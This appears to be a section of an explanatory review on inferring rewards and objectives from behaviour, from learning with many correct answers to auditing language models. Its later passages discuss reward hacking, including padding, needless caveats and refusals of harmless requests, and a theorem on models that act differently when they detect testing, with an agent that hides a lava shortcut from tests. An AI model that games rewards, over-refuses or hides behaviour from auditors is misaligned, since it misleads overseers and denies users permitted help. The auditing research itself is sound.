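A designer can also correct random mistakes without inferring a reward. In this example, an agent that always presses the button the expert presses more often earns the same 0.42. A reward is more useful when the expert rarely or never follows the best plan, for example because the expert plans only one turn ahead and misses a better route.

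Explaining the expert's choices is the most demanding aim. It requires the right behavioural model and a further observation or assumption that makes the reward identifiable, such as behaviour under a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment.

### Questions with many correct answers

A maths problem can have millions of correct written solutions, but a demonstrator shows only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a learner should aim to give any correct answer, without trying to reproduce how the demonstrator chooses among the correct ones.

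Reproducing the demonstrator's choice among correct answers can be much harder than finding a correct answer. Suppose there are infinitely many yes-or-no questions, both answers to each are correct, and the demonstrator chose every answer in advance by tossing a coin. A learner can answer every question correctly without any demonstrations, but no number of them will help it predict the demonstrator's answer to a new question.

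Modelling the demonstrator can also make the learner's answers worse. Suppose there are two theories about which answers to a question are correct. The true theory lists 11 answers, the false one lists 10, and only one answer is on both lists. The demonstrator always gives that answer. A learner that assumes the demonstrator picks evenly among the correct answers will favour the false theory, because the observed answer has a probability of 1/10 under that theory and 1/11 under the true one. If the learner then picks evenly from the false theory's list, it will be right only 10% of the time, and more demonstrations will make it more confident in the wrong theory. Joshi and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall arbitrarily close to zero in this way.

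The learner could have been right every time by giving the answer that is correct under both theories. Joshi and colleagues' method extends this idea to a list of N possible rewards, each of which marks every answer right or wrong. Every reward starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner adds up the weights of the rewards that mark each answer right and gives the answer with the highest total. It then sees the demonstrator's answer and deletes the rewards that mark it wrong. Among the remaining rewards, it doubles the weight of those that mark its own answer wrong, even though it never finds out whether its own answer was correct.

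The total weight never grows, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so the deletions remove at least as much weight as the doublings add. If the demonstrator is always correct, the learner never deletes the true reward, and it doubles that reward's weight after every mistake. After M mistakes, this weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the initial total of N, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With a million candidates, that means at most 19 mistakes. A simple majority vote among the surviving candidates can make a number of mistakes proportional to N.

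The learner may never discover which reward is true. Suppose only "yes" is correct under one candidate reward, both "yes" and "no" are correct under another, and the demonstrator always answers "yes". The demonstrations cannot show which candidate is true, but "yes" is correct under both. A learner can therefore match the demonstrator's score without identifying the reward, even when it also cannot reproduce the demonstrator's choices.

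If the learner can submit k answers and only the best one counts, the maximum number of mistakes falls to log N / log(k + 1), where N is the number of candidates. For a million candidates and nine answers, that is 6. Chakraborty and Ma prove that a similar reduction in the number of demonstrations is possible with imperfect demonstrators, but that it can disappear if one policy has to do well under every candidate.

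Modelling the demonstrator can still work well. If the demonstrator's policy is on a short list, it is enough to choose the policy that makes the demonstrations most likely. Joshi and colleagues' method also has to store a weight for every candidate reward, which is impossible for a neural network with billions of parameters. They leave open how to apply the idea to language models.

### Is the reward a shorter description of the task?

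Abbeel and Ng write that reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their grid world fits this description well, because its reward takes 64 weights, most of them zero, whereas a policy needs an action for each of 16,384 squares.

Joshi and colleagues give some general support for the claim that rewards are succinct. If an optimal demonstrator's policy is on a finite list, a designer can construct a list of rewards that is no longer than the list of policies and is enough to learn from. The reverse isn't true, because a single reward can have infinitely many optimal policies.

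An algorithm that infers a reward from behaviour may not recover the short one that a person would have written. The logarithm of a soft-optimal expert's policy, used as a reward, always fits the expert's behaviour, but it is as long as the policy and may not work in a new environment. Some policies, such as "always press button 1", are also shorter than any useful reward. To get actions from a reward, the agent must also plan, which takes computation and knowledge of the environment.

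The claim about transfer holds for the correct reward, but it is a poor reason to trust an inferred one. In the experiments by Villin and colleagues described earlier, a reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a copy of the expert's policy.

### Learning to reason from expert answers

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning applied to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Two methods from 2025 instead learn a reward from the expert's answers, then use it for reinforcement learning.

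In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train one model to play two roles. As a writer, it reasons about a question and answers it. As a critic, it compares the writer's answer with an expert's and tries to identify the expert's, or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for choosing correctly, and the writer earns one when the critic picks the writer's answer instead. Both can earn a partial reward for a tie. The demonstrations contain only answers, so the model has to learn on its own what reasoning helps.

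They trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of maths problems. In the poetry task, another language model, GPT-5, compares the model's poem with an expert's. The last column of the table shows the results of reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

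| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | Learned critic | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B (% correct) | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B (% correct) | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B (% correct) | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B (% correct) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B (% of comparisons won) | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

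The critic closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and the verifier on Countdown, and 37% to 64% of it on DeepMath. Some of this gain may come from reasoning before answering, which the fine-tuned models didn't learn to do. When Cai and colleagues had the 7B model add explanations to the expert's answers before fine-tuning, its DeepMath score rose to 48.6%, but doing this lowered the smaller models' scores.

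The critic is always given an expert's answer to the same question, so on maths problems it could learn to compare the final answers, much as a verifier would. Poems have no final answer to compare, so the poetry result is better evidence that a model can learn what makes an answer good. But the trained model won only a quarter of its poetry comparisons with the expert. The method also depends on details that keep training stable, such as having the critic review answers from earlier in training. Without this review, the smallest model's DeepMath score fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning.

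*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its method, Reasoning Adversarial IRL, trains a critic to separate good solutions from bad ones. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's own that reach the same final answer. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors added deliberately.

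The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In this version, the critic scores only the end of each solution.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Learned critic | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.1 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 49.7 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| MedReason (medical questions) | 70.8 | 71.2 | 74.6 |

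The learned critic beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and test, but the gains were large only on GSM8K. The verifier did best in all nine. When the critic scored every token instead, training was less stable, and one model's GSM8K score was only 38.4%.

The method has no separate verifier, but it checks the model's answers against the expert's final answers. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy fell from 56% to 31% when Fanconi and colleagues removed this check. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that the method would work for tasks such as essay writing, where a program can't easily tell whether two answers agree.

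The learned reward was also useful after training. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. Critics built on two other models, often trained on a different test, also improved the choice among a fine-tuned model's solutions in all 18 combinations, by up to 13 percentage points. This is evidence of transfer, but ranking existing solutions is an easier test than training a new model on the reward, because the new model can learn to produce solutions that the critic overrates.

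Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the critic could locate mistakes in reasoning. They inserted an error into correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the steepest drop in the critic's score. For the best critic, this drop was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. But the inserted errors were wrong numbers and swapped arithmetic signs, which the critic had seen in training, so it may be worse at finding the mistakes that models make on their own.

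## Can a language model's objective be inferred from its behaviour?

A reward model may score long answers too highly, or answers that agree with the user, and a language model trained on it can learn to produce them. An outside auditor often can't inspect the reward model and can only send prompts and read the answers. If the auditor could infer a reward function from those answers, it might help predict what the model would do with prompts that nobody has tried. Some reward function always fits the answers already seen, so an inferred one should be judged by how well it predicts the model's choices in new situations.

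The reward used in training can differ from the objective that best describes the trained model. The training reward is a program, and an experimenter who has it can compare it with the inferred reward. The objective describes what the model does. For example, one model trained with a reward for non-toxic text might learn to avoid cruelty, while another trained with the same reward might learn only to avoid certain words. The two models may behave differently when a user asks for a polite message that will humiliate a colleague.

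### Inferring the training reward from a change in behaviour

Developers usually train the model to earn a high reward while penalising divergence from the original model π₀, with a weight β. If training reaches the optimum, the formula from the courier example with a default policy gives

R(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + c(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and c(x) is the unknown constant for each prompt. Suppose training raises the probability of a polite answer from 20% to 80% and lowers that of a rude one from 80% to 20%. With β = 0.1, the polite answer's reward must be about 0.28 higher. But the formula gives a reward for any change in behaviour, including one caused by stopping the training too early.

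In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this reward from samples. They train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the original model. They tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The inferred rewards ranked answers much as the true ones did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89.

They then retrained the original model in several ways and had GPT-4 compare each resulting model with the audited model. A score of 50% means the two are equally good.

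| Model compared with the audited one | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Original model, without further training | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the audited model's answers | 38.5% |
| Trained on the inferred reward | 48.1% |
| Trained directly to prefer the audited model's answers to the original's | 49.6% |

The last method needs no separate reward and did slightly better, so inferring a reward wasn't necessary for reproducing the behaviour. However, an auditor can examine a separate reward. Beigi and colleagues split theirs into features and looked for those responsible for reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward. Using labelled examples of reward hacking, they found features that included padding and needless caveats. Penalising such features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

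This is good evidence that the features help control unwanted behaviour. But they come from the network Beigi and colleagues trained, so they don't show what the audited model computes. The auditor also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the problem, which makes unexpected kinds of hacking hard to find.

### Reconstructing a reward for non-toxic text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an earlier attempt with much smaller models in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained Pythia models of 70 and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, then looked for a reward that scores non-toxic sentences well above toxic ones. The reward was a weighted sum of features computed by the language model, and they adjusted only the weights. The reward classified 84% of sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

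These figures are weak evidence about the models' objectives. The main experiment used 1,500 sentences labelled toxic or non-toxic to represent text from before and after training. A weighted sum fitted to those labels will detect toxicity if the features allow it, whatever the audited model's objective is.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the original reward had cut the rate of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and the inferred reward cut it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the inferred reward cut the rate to 22.3%, close to the original reward's result, but the original had only cut it from 23.7% to 22.2%, so there was very little effect to reproduce.

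The method saved a candidate reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these candidates classified sentences about equally well but scored them quite differently. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. These differences probably reflect the fitting procedure, because all the candidates came from one training run on the same data. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest instead that they could reflect differences in human preferences.

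### Measuring the ambiguity

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compute a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They trained models with a toxicity classifier as the known reward, then paired short completions from the trained and original models for the same prompts. They assume the trained model's completion usually has the higher reward, with a probability given by the Bradley–Terry model. The reward is again a weighted sum of fixed features. They start with a normal distribution around zero for each weight and update these distributions after each of five rounds of data.

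The average inferred reward was higher for the trained model's completion in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate task with a reward for helpfulness, this happened in about 73% of pairs for both models.

Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For the 1B model, it was −196 after one round and −897 after five, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. The fall of 701 is a total over all the weights. With 2,000 weights, it would mean that each weight's standard deviation shrank by about 16% on average.

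Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the data arrive all at once or in five rounds. The narrowing must therefore come from extra data or from the approximation used to compute the distribution. This approximation treats the weights as independent, which can hide the ambiguity the auditor wants to measure.

Suppose swear words and capital letters always appear together. The data can then determine the sum of their weights but not each weight separately. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the data determine the sum to within about 0.1, each weight's true standard deviation is still about 0.71, but the best approximation that treats the weights as independent gives 0.1. The auditor would think both weights were known, although the data can't distinguish a model that avoids swearing from one that avoids capitals.

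The distribution is also meant to help detect unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward separated the affected outputs from the others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier's score had an AUC below 0.6. But the reward is a weighted sum of features, and its variance tends to grow as the features move away from their usual values. The correlation between the variance and a standard measure of that distance was 0.989, so the distance alone would probably have worked about as well.

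The strongest evidence comes from training new models on the inferred rewards. A model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxicity by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. This shows that the later rewards are safe to optimise under these conditions, but not that they match the true reward, since other rewards that penalise toxic text could give the same result.

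### Giving more weight to the pairs a reward gets wrong

Most pairs of completions are easy to explain and rule out few candidate reward functions. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on pairs where the current reward scores the wrong completion higher or scores the two almost equally. Its method adds a correction to the reward for these failures and requires a clearer gap between the two scores. It can identify failures from its own scores or from toxicity labels.

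The experiments used 20,000 pairs of completions for each family of models. The table gives results for Pythia-410M with one of the two standard methods tested. AUC and F1 measure how well the reward separates preferred completions from the others. The last column is the distance between the inferred and true scores after removing differences in scale and average.

| Method | F1 (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
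|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from its own scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues report that the version that uses its own scores came closest to the true reward, but their figures show that it was further away than the standard method. It was still the best classifier. In a retraining test on another small model, a failure-aware reward reduced toxic output to about 6%, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward. That is a practical gain, even if the scores are less accurate.

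Patel and colleagues also prove that the failure constraints shrink the set of possible rewards, but these constraints may exclude the true one. Suppose both models complete a prompt harmlessly and the true reward slightly favours the original model's completion. The method treats this pair as a failure and requires the trained model's completion to score clearly higher, which rules out the true reward.

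In all three toxicity studies, the reward is calculated from the completion alone, without the prompt. This puts completions for every prompt on the same scale, which removes the unknown constant for each prompt. But such a reward cannot represent an objective that depends on the prompt, such as "repeat an insult only when asked to translate it". The apparent success of these methods therefore depends partly on the choice of toxicity, which can mostly be judged from the completion alone.

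### Predicting the model's choices

Another approach is to describe the trained model's choices without trying to recover its training reward. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI which of eight phrases someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They then used a theory of polite human speech to explain the choices with three weights, one for being informative, one for being kind, and one for appearing to strike a certain balance between the two.

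Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, which is a useful check on the method. On held-out answers, the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. However, random weights are an easy baseline, and the held-out answers came from the same kinds of scenario as the answers used for fitting. Fitting a three-part objective also can't reveal a fourth motive, such as wanting to keep the conversation going.

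In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues recorded 3,194 decisions by the language model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They then inferred how much the model valued each state. The inferred values correctly predicted 45.2% of held-out actions when the model had reasoned first, and 29.2% when it had to act without reasoning. Guessing among the four possible actions would be right 25% of the time.

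The same method recovered much more of the structure in an optimal planner's actions, so the method alone doesn't explain the poor result. In three examples, the model correctly wrote that a wall blocked its way and then moved into it. Its behaviour may not follow any simple value function closely enough for accurate prediction.

### Predicting an agent with unknown beliefs

An auditor can fail to predict an agent's behaviour even when the auditor knows the agent's objective and the agent pursues it perfectly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that knows what each of its actions does in training. The auditor sees the same results but doesn't know what the agent believes about situations that didn't arise in training.

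In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to help as many patients as possible. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Half of these recover with treatment 0 and all of them with treatment 1. Among the other 60%, a third recover whichever treatment they receive. Overall, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1, so the AI chooses treatment 1.

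Now every patient also takes a second drug that ensures good blood pressure. The training data include outcomes for the 40% who had good blood pressure without the second drug, but not how the other 60% respond once their blood pressure improves.

| Treatment | Will recover | Won't recover | Unknown | Possible recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% to 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% to 100% |

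Treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better than treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both agree with the training data. Under one, the recovery rates with the second drug are 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, so the AI keeps choosing treatment 1. Under the other, they are 80% and 40%, so it switches to treatment 0. No amount of data from the original setting can show which model the AI has.

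The unknown share is large here because most patients never had good blood pressure in training. If 80% had instead had good blood pressure, and all of them had recovered with treatment 1 and none with treatment 0, then treatment 1 would work for at least 80% of patients after the change and treatment 0 for at most 20%. The auditor could then be sure which treatment the AI would choose.

Uncertainty about the objective widens the range. Suppose the AI pursues its own measure of health, which is met in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure shows recovery. By the AI's measure, treatment 1 could be up to 64 points worse than treatment 0, instead of 40. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the auditor knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, behaviour in training can't rule out either choice.

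### When behaviour may depend on being tested

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a theorem about models whose behaviour may depend on clues about whether they are being tested. The theorem also assumes that the auditor sees behaviour in only a limited set of situations, and that two of the possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere. It follows that the auditor can't use the tests to tell these two objectives apart, however often the tests are repeated.

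The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the third assumption. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent is supposed to cross lava by a bridge. Guardrails are visible in every test but in only half of the real layouts. One agent always takes the bridge, while another takes a shortcut through the lava when it sees few guardrails, so both pass every test. The theorem doesn't imply that real models behave like the second agent, or that tests can't find other faults.

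In earlier sections, varying the environment was enough to identify the reward, assuming that the expert followed the same behavioural model in every environment. A language model that recognises when it is being tested may violate this assumption.

Santos-Grueiro also proves that a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use only as far as the model can tell them apart. Suppose the model's only clue is a phrase that appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real conversations. The probability of any response can then differ by at most 20 percentage points between the two. A model that misbehaves whenever the phrase is missing will do so in 40% of tests, so the auditor will probably notice. A model can hide a behaviour from tests completely only by responding to circumstances that never occur in them, such as access to a real bank account. Realistic tests therefore help, though some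 circumstances are too dangerous or expensive to reproduce.

### Varied tests and evidence from inside the model

Auditors can respond to these limits by testing a model in more kinds of situation. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent has also learned the effects of its actions in other environments, auditors can use the agent's results there to narrow the range of predictions. For example, if the new setting changes both blood pressure and diet, data from a setting that changed only blood pressure would help.

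Asking a language model for a cruel message without rude words would help show whether its objective is to avoid cruelty or to avoid certain words. The toxicity studies mainly tested whether rewards could classify text or retrain a model, so they provide little evidence on how much such prompts would narrow down the possible objectives.

Auditors with access to a model's internals can also examine what information it encodes and how it chooses actions. Okcu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the state of the grid from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probes correctly identified whether it had the key 100% of the time and located it to within one square 95.5% of the time. After the model had reasoned, these figures fell to 89.5% and 60.8%, although its actions had become more consistent with its inferred beliefs and values.

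They also interrupted the model during its reasoning and forced it to choose an action immediately. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning stated a decision explicitly, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically about 500 tokens before the statement. An auditor can therefore learn the model's choice well before the model writes it down.

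Finding out what produces the choice is harder. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model a piece of its reasoning from another decision, the forced action followed that reasoning. Editing the model's internal activity gave them only limited control, even where probes could read that activity well. A probe can therefore show that a model has some information without showing that its decision depends on that information.
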